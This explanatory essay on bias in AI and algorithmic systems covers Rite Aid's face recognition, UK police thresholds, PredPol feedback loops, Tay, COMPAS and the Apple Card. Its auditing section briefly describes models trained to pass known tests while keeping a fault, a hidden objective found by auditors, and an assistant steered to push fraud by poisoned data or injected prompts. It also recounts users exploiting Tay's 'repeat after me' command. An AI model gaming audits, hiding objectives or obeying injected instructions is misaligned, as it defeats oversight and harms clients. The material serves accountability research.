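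People can still recognise some answers as fairer than others. In a Stanford and Dartmouth study of 10,000 Americans, participants preferred neutral answers even over ones that matched their own party's view. Harrison (2025) reports that a small change to the prompt made many of the study's models more neutral. But giving equal space to both sides of a factual question, such as whether people are warming the climate, would mislead users. Anyone who orders or promises a neutral chatbot must therefore decide which questions are settled, and that decision is often political.

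## How customers and users shape the results

Google and xAI ran the chatbots they had built, so the instructions that went wrong were their own. Many other AI products are sold to customers, who decide which people to use them on, how strong a match has to be, and what staff should do with the result. Suresh and Guttag's term "deployment bias" covers customers who use a product for a purpose its builders did not intend, but customers can also treat people unfairly while using a product for its intended purpose.

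### Rite Aid's watchlist

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition software from two vendors to spot suspected shoplifters. Cameras photographed people as they entered a shop, and the software compared each face with a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people. When a similarity score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, staff received an alert on their phones. Most entries on the list carried an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

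The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Rite Aid over this. In its complaint, the FTC (2023) quotes the company's internal records, but the two sides settled, so no court has decided whether the allegations are true.

According to the FTC, many of the photographs were too poor to use. Rite Aid's rules called for evenly lit pictures of people facing the camera, and one vendor warned that an entry without a good photo was not useful. But the company trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". Staff took many pictures from cameras that did not adjust to changes in daylight, and sometimes photographed a video monitor. One entry set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 shops from New York to Los Angeles.

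Rite Aid allegedly never tested the software's accuracy, before or after installing it. It did not ask the first vendor for test results, and that vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. Staff recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts, so the company could not calculate how many were false. Even so, staff recorded thousands of false matches between December 2019 and July 2020.

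Shop staff were the only check on Rite Aid's facial recognition software, and they had little information for judging its matches. Their alerts usually left out the similarity score. Their training dealt mainly with how to use the app, and Rite Aid rarely confirmed that anyone had taken it. Staff were supposed to call out a person's name before asking them to leave, but most entries on the watchlist had no name. When an alert told staff only to observe a customer, they recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing them. In one shop, staff called the police about a Black woman whom the software had matched with a photo of "a white lady with blonde hair".

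### Why a long watchlist produces mostly false alerts

Even accurate software can produce mostly false alerts if the watchlist is long and few customers are on it. Let *N* be the number of faces on the list, *p* the chance of wrongly matching a customer with any one of them, *q* the share of customers who really are on the list, and *d* the share of those people whom the software detects. If the comparisons are independent:

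Share of alerts that are correct = *qd* / (*qd* + (1 − *q*)[1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*])

Suppose 1,000 people visit a shop each day and one of them is on the list. The software detects nine in ten such people, and it wrongly matches two faces once in 5 million comparisons. With 20,000 faces on the list, each customer who isn't on it has a 0.4% chance of causing an alert. The shop gets about four false alerts a day and 0.9 correct ones, so 82% of its alerts are false.

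With the same software and threshold, if the shop used a list of 1,000 local suspects that still included the day's real suspect, there would be one false alert every five days, and only 18% of alerts would be false. Rite Aid's lists were not local. The FTC counted more than 5,000 alerts over an eight-month period in shops more than 100 miles from the one that had added the person.

Unequal error rates make the problem worse for some groups. If the software wrongly matched one group's faces five times as often as other groups' faces, and one in 1,000 of that group's customers was on the long list, about 96% of alerts about that group would be false.

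### Which shops, and whose faces

Rite Aid gave priority to "urban" areas and shops along public transport routes when it installed face recognition. About 80% of its shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with face recognition were in other areas. Shops in those other areas were therefore about six times as likely to have it. Reuters had found a similar pattern in Manhattan and central Los Angeles in 2020, according to ID Tech Wire. This choice would expose more Black, Asian and Latino customers to false accusations even if the software were equally accurate for everybody.

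The FTC also alleges that the software was more likely to produce false positives in shops in Black and Asian communities than in white ones. The complaint's evidence is indirect. Alerts in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group were significantly more likely to have low similarity scores, and low-scoring alerts were more likely to be false. The complaint contains no false positive rates by race, and Rite Aid's records were probably too incomplete to calculate them. Worse cameras or lighting in those shops could also have lowered the scores. Still, the allegation is consistent with the gaps that NIST found in its laboratory tests.

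Rite Aid replied that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations about face recognition. It said they concerned a pilot that had run in a limited number of shops and ended more than three years earlier, before the investigation began. Reuters had counted 200 shops. The company's statement gave no accuracy figures.

In the settlement, the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order barred it from using face recognition in its shops for five years and required it to delete the photos and any algorithms derived from them. Before using any other biometric surveillance on customers, the company had to test it under real conditions, account for what staff do, and measure whether errors differed by race, sex, age or disability. Such a test could catch faults that a vendor's laboratory test would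 miss. The requirement had little time to take effect, because Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025 (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*).

### One police algorithm at five thresholds

Tests of the software that British police use to search the Police National Database offer better evidence of how much a customer's settings matter. For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory ran the software on the same photos at five thresholds. To measure false positives, the laboratory searched for people who were not in the test database of roughly 180,000 photos, so any match was wrong.

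| Threshold | True matches found | False positives: white people | Asian people | Black people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 cut the false positive rate for Black women by almost nine percentage points and lost 1.6% of true matches. At 0.90 the false positives disappeared, but the software then found 98% of the Asian people who were in the database and only 87% of the Black people.

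The test photos were mostly clear, but a stricter threshold loses more correct matches with blurred security footage. That helps explain why searches produced far fewer possible matches when police leaders briefly raised the threshold. Some of the discarded matches were false, so the loss of correct matches was smaller than the total drop. According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the leaders learned of the bias in September 2024, and officials will not disclose the current threshold. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, heard about the bias more than a year later, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

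The police also choose whose pictures to search for. A false match mostly affects someone of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the picture. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false candidates. When the National Physical Laboratory assumed that searches had the same demographic mix as arrests, their share fell to 9%, still far above their 1% share of the arrests. Unlike the real database, the test database held equal numbers of people from each group, so these figures do not estimate how many Black women police have wrongly suspected.

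The government relies on people to catch the errors. The Home Office (2025) explains in its summary of the tests that a trained operator and then an investigator must review each match and look for other evidence. Police make about 25,000 searches a month. But inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026). In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Some users also searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several people.

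It is unclear how often this has harmed anyone. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database. A committee letter published by the UK Parliament has since cited allegations that face recognition led to wrongful arrests of men from ethnic minorities.

Customers also decide when to upgrade. The police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when 5.9 was current, and Cognitec says later versions significantly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has bought a replacement and reports that it shows no significant differences between groups at suitable settings. In November 2026, the Home Office announced plans for an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*.

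### PredPol and the feedback loop

A customer's decisions can also change the data from which a model learns next. PredPol, an American company that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, sold software that forecast where crimes would happen. Its published method borrowed from the study of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while:

Forecast rate = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

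Here μ is an area's base rate and *t*ᵢ is the time of each earlier incident. The parameter θ sets how much an incident raises the forecast, and ω sets how fast that effect fades. The method used no information about residents' race or income.

However, police records contain only the crimes that police learn about. Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but past patrols left 60 records in A and 40 in B. Each week, police send all ten patrols to the district with more records, and every patrol records one crime wherever it goes.

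| Week | Records in A | Records in B | A's share of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 70 | 40 | 64% |
| 5 | 110 | 40 | 73% |
| 10 | 160 | 40 | 80% |

By week ten, A appears to have four times as much crime as B. If police instead divided the patrols in proportion to the records, they would send six to A and four to B every week. A's share would stay at 60%, and the software's results would never show that the districts were alike.

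#### When the loop runs away

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out what happens in the long run when patrols follow the records in proportion. Let *n* be the number of records in a district and λ the chance that a patrol there finds a crime. Then:

P(next record comes from A) = *n*<sub>A</sub>λ<sub>A</sub> / (*n*<sub>A</sub>λ<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub>λ<sub>B</sub>)

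If the two districts have equal crime rates, the final split of patrols depends on the starting records and chance. If the rates differ even slightly, such as 10% and 11%, the district with the higher rate eventually gets every patrol.

The loop can take a very long time to shift patrols. If both districts start with the same number of records, the 10% district's records have to grow about 58-fold before the other district gets even 60% of the patrols. The loop runs faster when the software discards old records, as PredPol's did, or when police send all patrols to the top-ranked area.

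In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac had already simulated PredPol's algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. They compared its forecasts with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey. The algorithm would have directed police towards Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar between the two groups. When the simulated patrols added new records, the algorithm kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods.

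Ensign and colleagues used the same data to compare Oakland's most heavily recorded area with one picked at random. The first area had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the second (609 versus seven), but its estimated drug use was only 1.6 times as high. If patrols had been divided between the two areas in proportion to drug use, the first would have received 61% of them. In a simulation that learned only from what patrols found, the first area ended up receiving all of them.

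They also propose a remedy that leaves the software unchanged. If 90% of patrols go to A, police should discard 90% of the crimes patrols find there and 10% of those they find in B. Suppose the two districts have equal crime rates and each patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime. On average, 100 patrols would record nine crimes in A and one in B, and 0.9 from each district would remain after the discards. This works only if patrols are equally good at finding crime in both places.

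#### Does using reported crimes break the loop?

PredPol told its critics that it used crimes reported by victims, not arrests. That is a serious objection to the Oakland simulations, because they used drug crimes, which rarely have a victim who calls the police. If only victims' reports enter the data, and patrols do not affect who makes a report, then patrolling an area does not add data that sends more patrols there.

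Combining reported crimes with those police discover weakens the feedback loop but doesn't end it. Of the two Oakland areas with the most recorded crime, the busier one should get 57% of the patrols. The equation that Ensign and colleagues derive gives it 60% when reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, and 100% when only discovered crimes count. In their simulations, PredPol's own algorithm was less stable and remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes.

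Reports can also be skewed without a feedback loop. If two districts each have 100 burglaries, and victims report 60 in one and 40 in the other, the first will get 60% of the patrols. That share will not grow, but it will not correct itself either. Ensign's team also assumed that patrols do not affect how many crimes people report, and suspected that this assumption brought their results closer to the correct split. If patrols do affect reporting, part of the feedback loop returns.

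The best evidence about PredPol's real forecasts comes from a 2021 investigation by the news sites The Markup and Gizmodo. Their reporters analysed more than 5 million predictions, found on an unsecured server, for 38 police agencies. In most of these places, the software forecast crime more often in neighbourhoods with more Black, Latino and poor residents. The company called the data erroneous and incomplete, and repeated that its software relied on victims' reports.

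The software forecast more crime in some neighbourhoods than in others, but the study could not show that a feedback loop had caused this disparity. Crime may have been more common in the neighbourhoods with more forecasts, or victims there may have reported more of it. Separating these explanations would require a measure of crime that does not depend on the police, such as a survey of victims in each area. It is also unclear how much the forecasts changed policing. In the cities that supplied arrest records, the reporters found similar arrest rates in an area whether or not the software had forecast a crime there that day. The feedback loop is well established in theory and simulation, but its effect in the cities that bought PredPol remains conjecture.

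### Tay

Members of the public can also shape a product's output. On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot aimed at young Americans, on Twitter. Tay would post whatever users typed after "repeat after me", and some users, including some organising on the message board 4chan, used this to make it publish racist and antisemitic messages. Tay also produced some offensive replies without the command. Microsoft took it offline within a day.

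Two days later Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised and blamed a "coordinated attack" that had exploited a vulnerability. He acknowledged that the company had failed to prepare for this kind of attack, although it had tested Tay with varied groups of users. He also pointed out that about 40 million people were using XiaoIce, Microsoft's chatbot in China. The comparison suggests that Tay's users caused the problem, but the two products also differed in language and in the rules they operated under.

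Tay is weak evidence of the effects of biased training data, though lists of biased AI often present it as an example. Users dictated some of its offensive posts through a command that made it repeat their words. Tay did not need to have learned anything to do this, so Microsoft could have prevented those posts by removing the command, but not by improving the training data. The cause of the other offensive replies is unclear. They could have come from the public data Microsoft used to build Tay, from what Tay learned from users after its release, or from phrases it picked up within a conversation. Microsoft said it had cleaned and filtered the public data, but outsiders could not check this, and the company never published enough to establish which source was responsible.

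## Cases where measures of bias disagree

People disagreed about whether the Apple Card and COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to predict reoffending, were biased at all. In most of the other cases so far, people argued about how large a disparity was or what had caused it.

COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10. Its maker, Northpointe (now called equivant), labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In 2016 the non-profit news organisation ProPublica reported that the company collected answers to 137 questions about each defendant and kept its calculations secret. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of those questions concern a defendant's needs and do not affect the risk score.

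### One set of mistakes, two error rates

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* examined scores from 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida, which used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Reporters got the scores through a public records request and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, and treated a medium or high score as a sign that someone was at risk of reoffending.

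| | Black, flagged | Black, not flagged | White, flagged | White, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 1,369 | 532 | 505 | 461 |
| Not rearrested | 805 | 990 | 349 | 1,139 |

Three rates summarise these counts for each group:

False positive rate (FPR) = flagged but not rearrested / everyone not rearrested

False negative rate (FNR) = rearrested but not flagged / everyone rearrested

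Positive predictive value (PPV) = flagged and rearrested / everyone flagged

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 805 / 1,795 = 45% | 349 / 1,488 = 23% |
| FNR | 532 / 1,901 = 28% | 461 / 966 = 48% |
| PPV | 1,369 / 2,174 = 63% | 505 / 854 = 59% |

ProPublica called COMPAS biased because its errors differed by race. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those with a new arrest, it had failed to flag white defendants far more often than Black defendants.

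In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias. Its defence rests on the third row, which shows that flagged defendants had similar rearrest rates whatever their race, so a flag meant about the same thing for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three researchers from outside the company, also defended the score in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* after checking its calibration. They found rearrest rates for Black and white defendants of 35% and 29% at low risk, 56% and 53% at medium risk, and 75% and 73% at high risk.

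ProPublica and Northpointe counted the same mistakes, the 805 Black and 349 white defendants who were flagged but had no new arrest. ProPublica divided each count by the number of defendants in that group with no new arrest, while Northpointe divided it by the number flagged. Northpointe's measure gives an error rate of 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants, so white defendants fared slightly worse on it.

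### Why the rates cannot all match

The disagreement follows from arithmetic, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed. Take a group of *N* people, of whom a share *p* reoffend. The score flags a share 1 − FNR of the reoffenders, which makes *Np*(1 − FNR) correct flags. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Dividing the wrong flags by *N*(1 − *p*), the number of people who do not reoffend, gives:

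FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score is used on two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, 60% of the people it flags reoffend (a PPV of 0.6), and it misses 35% of those who reoffend (an FNR of 0.35). In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The score flags 325 of them and about 217 of the other 500, so the false positive rate (FPR) is 43%. In the second group, 400 people reoffend. The score flags 260 of them and about 173 of the other 600, so the FPR is 29%. The false positive rates differ by 14 percentage points even though the PPV and FNR are the same in both groups.

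In Broward County, the rearrest rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If the Black defendants' rate had also been 39%, with the same positive predictive value and false negative rate, their false positive rate would have been 27% instead of 45%. The difference in rearrest rates therefore accounts for most of the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found.

When groups reoffend at different rates, a developer can equalise at most two of three measures across them: positive predictive value (PPV), false positive rate and false negative rate. Chouldechova calculates that if COMPAS had kept its PPV equal and cut the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, it would have missed about 70% of Black reoffenders. She suggests that it may sometimes be better to let the PPVs differ, for example by using a separate cut-off for each group.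 US courts are suspicious of government decisions that explicitly depend on race, so separate cut-offs could be hard to defend legally.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities, without any cut-off. They set three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend.
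- People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

Let *y* be the average score of people who reoffend and *x* the average score of people who do not. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to *p*, its rate of reoffending, so:

*p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, which rearranges to (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*)

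If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but *p* is not, the equation can hold for both groups only when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. Everyone who reoffends then has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0, so the predictions are perfect.

The only other exception is when the groups reoffend at equal rates. In that case, giving everybody the same score meets all three conditions, though such a score is useless. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can nearly meet the three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' rates are nearly equal. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, so a judge who estimates risk without software faces the same conflict.

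### Which measure should count?

The argument for comparing error rates is that a flag can lead to a harsher penalty. Chouldechova shows that if a flag adds a fixed penalty, the average penalty among people who do not reoffend differs between groups by that penalty times the difference in false positive rates. With the Broward figures, if a flag added 12 months to a sentence, Black defendants with no new arrest would serve 2.6 months more on average than white defendants with no new arrest. Differences in their records explain only part of this gap. Among defendants of the same age and sex, with the same number of earlier offences and level of charge, she found that the odds of a false positive were still 1.7 times as high for Black defendants.

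*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that error rates can also differ when a court treats everyone with the same risk alike. Suppose every defendant has either a 20% or a 60% chance of reoffending, and a court that knows these risks detains only the higher-risk people. Three-quarters of group A and half of group B are at higher risk. Out of 1,000 people in A, the court detains 750, including 300 of the 500 who would not have reoffended, so the false positive rate is 60%. Out of 1,000 in B, it detains 500, including 200 of the 600 who would not have reoffended, so the rate is 33%. To equalise the rates, the court would have to release some higher-risk people in A or detain some lower-risk people in B.

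Calibration is also a weak safeguard. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to avoid minority applicants and so estimates risk from their neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If minority and white residents of each neighbourhood default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, but the bank still turns away creditworthy people who live in riskier areas.

COMPAS scores were not equally calibrated for women and men. In ProPublica's data from Broward County, 47.5% of women labeled high-risk were rearrested within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same label. The score overstated women's risk, so it was biased against them by Northpointe's own standard of calibration. Northpointe offered a version for women, but the county did not use it.

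### Faults in the analyses

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found an error in the data that both sides had used. The court records ended on 1 April 2016, so they covered less than two years of follow-up for anyone the county had scored after 1 April 2014. ProPublica left out the people in this group who had not been arrested again but kept 998 who had.

Removing those 998 people lowers the rearrest rate from 51% to 43% for Black defendants and from 39% to 30% for white defendants. The false positive rates stay the same because they count only people with no new arrest. The correction weakens Northpointe's case more, because the PPV falls to 55% for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants. A flag was therefore less reliable than either side had thought, and the gap between the groups grows from about four points to six.

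Flores and colleagues objected that ProPublica had counted medium scores as flags. When they counted only high scores, the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. This narrowed the gap in percentage points, but the rate for Black defendants was then nearly three times the rate for white defendants, up from about twice. They also said that Northpointe had developed the score for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial. If so, the county was using the score on people it wasn't developed for, and ProPublica was right to test it as the county used it.

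ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* wrongly concludes that a flagged white defendant was more likely to reoffend than a flagged Black one. It bases this on the groups' likelihood ratios, (1 − FNR)/FPR, which were 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. But by ProPublica's own counts, 63% of flagged Black defendants reoffended, compared with 59% of flagged white defendants. The likelihood ratio measures how much a flag raises the odds of rearrest, and those odds were higher for Black defendants before any flag. A flag raised them from 1.06 to 1.70 for Black defendants and from 0.65 to 1.45 for white defendants.

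ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to be flagged than white defendants of similar age, sex and criminal history who had the same outcome. But its model used only three age bands, although age was the strongest predictor of a flag. If Black defendants were younger on average within each band, the model's estimate of the effect of race would have included some of the effect of age.

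*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* used public data to reconstruct part of the COMPAS formula. COMPAS appeared to depend on age in a more complicated way than Northpointe's guide stated, and once the study accounted for this, COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race. The study also found signs that COMPAS scores may often be miscalculated. As long as the formula is secret, outsiders can only infer what role race or its proxies play in it.

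### Rearrest is not reoffending

ProPublica and Northpointe both checked COMPAS's predictions against arrests, but courts want to know who will commit another crime. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some people counted as false positives had therefore probably reoffended without getting caught.

Measuring reoffending by rearrest can distort the comparison if police catch reoffenders in one group more often than in another. Suppose a score flags 100 people in each of two groups, and police rearrest 60 people in each, all of them guilty, so the PPV is 60% for both. If police catch 90% of reoffenders in group A but only 75% in group B, about 67 of the flagged people in A reoffended and 80 of those in B. A flag therefore overstates the risk of people in A compared with people in B. Each group also appears to have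 40 false positives, but about seven of those in A and 20 of those in B had reoffended without being caught.

Corbett-Davies and Goel note that police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same low-level offences, such as minor drug use. Uneven patrols may be one reason, and they can also cause feedback loops in predictive policing. Developers sometimes predict arrests for violent crime instead, because researchers believe those are less skewed.

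A score can thus look fair as a predictor of rearrest but be unfair as a predictor of reoffending, much as the health risk score was calibrated for cost but not for illness. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) presents a method for calculating how much unrecorded offences could change an assessment of a score's fairness, and applies it to COMPAS. The result depends on what is assumed about those offences. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) repeats the analysis and warns that unrealistic assumptions can create a false sense of security.

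*A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) points out that a perfect model satisfies both sides' measures but keeps any unfairness in the outcome it predicts. A model that correctly predicted every rearrest would make no errors about either group, but it would reproduce any unfairness in whom the police arrest.

### The Apple Card

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019, and Goldman decided who got credit and how much. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state that treats most of a couple's property as shared. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. One of Apple's co-founders then reported that he, too, had received much better terms than his wife.

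New York's financial regulator investigated, and published its findings in the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Its staff reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and obtained data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants from the card's launch until the complaints began. They analysed the data by regression, which in a simple form looks like this:

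Credit limit = *a* + *b* × (1 for a woman, 0 for a man) + *c* × (credit characteristics) + error

If *b* is close to zero, women get about the same limit as men with the same credit characteristics. The department reported that such men and women had similar outcomes, and found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or unlawful disparate impact. Goldman also had to explain its decision about each person who had complained to the department. It cited factors such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments, all of which lenders may legally consider.

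This is much stronger evidence than a few couples' experiences, but outsiders cannot check it. The department did not publish the size of any difference between men and women, the margin of error or the characteristics in its regression. It also did not explain how its analysts knew applicants' sex, which the bank was not allowed to consider.

#### Why spouses are a poor comparison

A counterfactual audit would send the bank two applications that differed only in the applicant's sex. Applications from two spouses usually differ in more than that, because spouses who share a home and a bank account usually still have separate credit histories. The New York State Department of Financial Services found that, in some couples who complained, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other only one. An authorised user of a partner's card may also build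 a weaker credit record than the account holder, even if both pay the bills.

Posts on Twitter also don't show how common such gaps were. Millions of Americans applied for the card in its first months, so some couples were bound to receive very different limits. Couples in which the wife got the higher limit had less reason to post about sex discrimination.

After the complaints, Goldman reviewed both wives' files and raised their limits to match their husbands'. This shows the bank was willing to lend them more, but not that their sex had affected the first decision.

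The department did criticise Goldman's lack of transparency. Federal law requires lenders to explain a refusal but not a low limit, and the bank made cardholders wait six months before they could appeal, a rule it dropped after the complaints. Apple's website now describes the kinds of data the bank uses.

#### What the finding leaves open

Comparing people with the same credit characteristics cannot reveal a disparity that comes from differences in those characteristics. Suppose a bank gives a $10,000 limit to everyone with a long credit history and $4,000 to everyone else. If 60% of men and 40% of women have long histories, the average limit is $7,600 for men and $6,400 for women. A regression that controls for credit history would find no effect of sex, although women get $1,200 less on average. Whether that gap is unfair depends partly on how well a long history predicts repayment and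 partly on why fewer women have one.

The New York State Department of Financial Services acknowledges that lawful factors such as income, assets and credit history often reflect past discrimination. Until Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the 1970s, women typically needed a man to co-sign a loan. Credit records can also leave out evidence in a borrower's favour. Payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans, do not usually report repayments, but unpaid loans often appear on credit reports. This hurts people with little access to banks, who are disproportionately from minority communities.

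An estimate based on a short credit history may be right on average for people with such histories but wrong for a woman who has reliably paid the household's bills from her husband's account. In an experiment after the launch, some applicants with little or no credit history let Goldman look at which Apple devices they had bought and how they paid. Goldman gave those it approved a limit of up to $2,500. It ended the experiment after concluding that the extra data did not make its decisions more accurate.

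## Working out a cause from outside

New York's regulator could settle much of the Apple Card dispute because it could demand the bank's records. Most people who find a disparity in an AI product can't demand the company's records. They can often show that an output was biased, but they need different evidence to show how the bias got in. Obermeyer and colleagues write that without a product's training data, objective and prediction method, "we can only guess as to the actual mechanisms".

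### Four levels of access

What investigators can establish depends on what they can see and what they can change.

| Access | What it can establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether results differ between groups | PredPol's forecasts |
| Controlled inputs and outputs | Whether one feature of the input changes the result | Swapping names on résumés |
| Training data and objective | What the model learned to predict, and from which examples | The records behind the health risk score |
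| The ability to change one part and measure again | Whether that part causes the disparity | Retraining the health score on a new label |

Most outside audits only feed a system controlled inputs and examine its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this kind of testing, because it yields evidence about the actual product and an auditor can easily query software repeatedly. When Google lobbied the European Union over its AI law in 2021, it went further and claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs.

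Testing a system from outside may be enough to measure its performance, but not to find the cause of a bias. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that someone who can only send queries cannot study a model separately from the filters around it. The results also depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try, and a developer who knows the tests can train a model to pass them without removing the underlying fault.

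Casper and colleagues distinguish access to a model's internals from access to information about its development, such as code, documentation and training data. Anyone can download Meta's Llama models and inspect their *weights* (the numbers a model learns in training), but not the text used to train them. Tracing a problem to a dataset or a design decision requires information about development. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators of the leading models "rarely — if ever" receive training data or access to internals.

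*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted document store, malicious instructions in a prompt, a model update or weak checks on transactions. The firm can examine its logs, prompts and documents, but only the model's provider can test whether the training data was responsible. A regulator who sees only the outputs has to experiment on an imitation of the system, and can have little confidence in the result. The provider may also update the model without notice, in which case outsiders would be testing a different version from the one that failed.

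More access to a model helps auditors, but how much it helps varies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites an exercise in which auditors searched a model for a hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found it, while a team that could only send queries did not. In separate research on detecting deception, however, methods that used a model's internals did only slightly better than those that used its outputs. Companies do not see everything either, since outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that may not appear in controlled tests (*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, 2026).

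### One gap, three possible causes

Suppose an employer's screening software passes 10% of men and 5% of women. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, chance would almost never produce a gap this large. Suppose also that one in ten applicants of each sex could do the job well, so the software is biased by that standard. Half of the capable women qualified through a training scheme for women, and the other half qualified in the same ways as men.

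The cause might be biased past decisions. The model learned from 10,000 men and 10,000 women, each labeled by whether they were hired. Recruiters hired all 1,000 capable men but only 500 of the 1,000 capable women, because they turned away everyone from the scheme.

The cause might instead be a thin sample. In this case the labels are accurate, because every past applicant took a fair work test, but the data covers 9,900 men and only 100 women. Ten of those women are capable, and five of those ten came through the scheme. The developers set the model to ignore any term that appears on fewer than ten résumés, a common way to reduce noise, so it never learns how well the scheme predicts ability.

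Or the model might be sound but used with the wrong cut-off. The employer has two offices, and somebody at the second typed a cut-off of 90 instead of 80. The software passes 11% of applicants at the first office and 1% at the second, whatever their sex. But 90% of the men apply to the first office, compared with 40% of the women. Overall, the software passes 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10% of men and 0.4 × 11% + 0.6 × 1% = 5% of women.

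| Test | Biased past decisions | Thin sample | Wrong threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a man's name for a woman's | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Swap the scheme for a familiar qualification | Score rises | Score rises | No effect |
| Find the scheme's graduates in the training data | 500, all labelled "not hired" | 5, all labelled "capable" | 500, all labelled "capable" |
| Retrain with the work test as the label | Gap closes | Gap stays | Gap stays |
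| Retrain with 10,000 women | Gap stays | Gap closes | Gap stays |
| Correct the cut-off | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap closes |

Someone who has only the totals cannot tell the three causes apart. Results for each office would reveal a wrong threshold, because in that case men and women at the same office pass at the same rate. The usual name-swapping audit finds nothing in any of the three cases, so it could wrongly clear the software. An auditor who thought to swap the scheme for another qualification could rule out the threshold, but would need the training data to choose between the other two causes.

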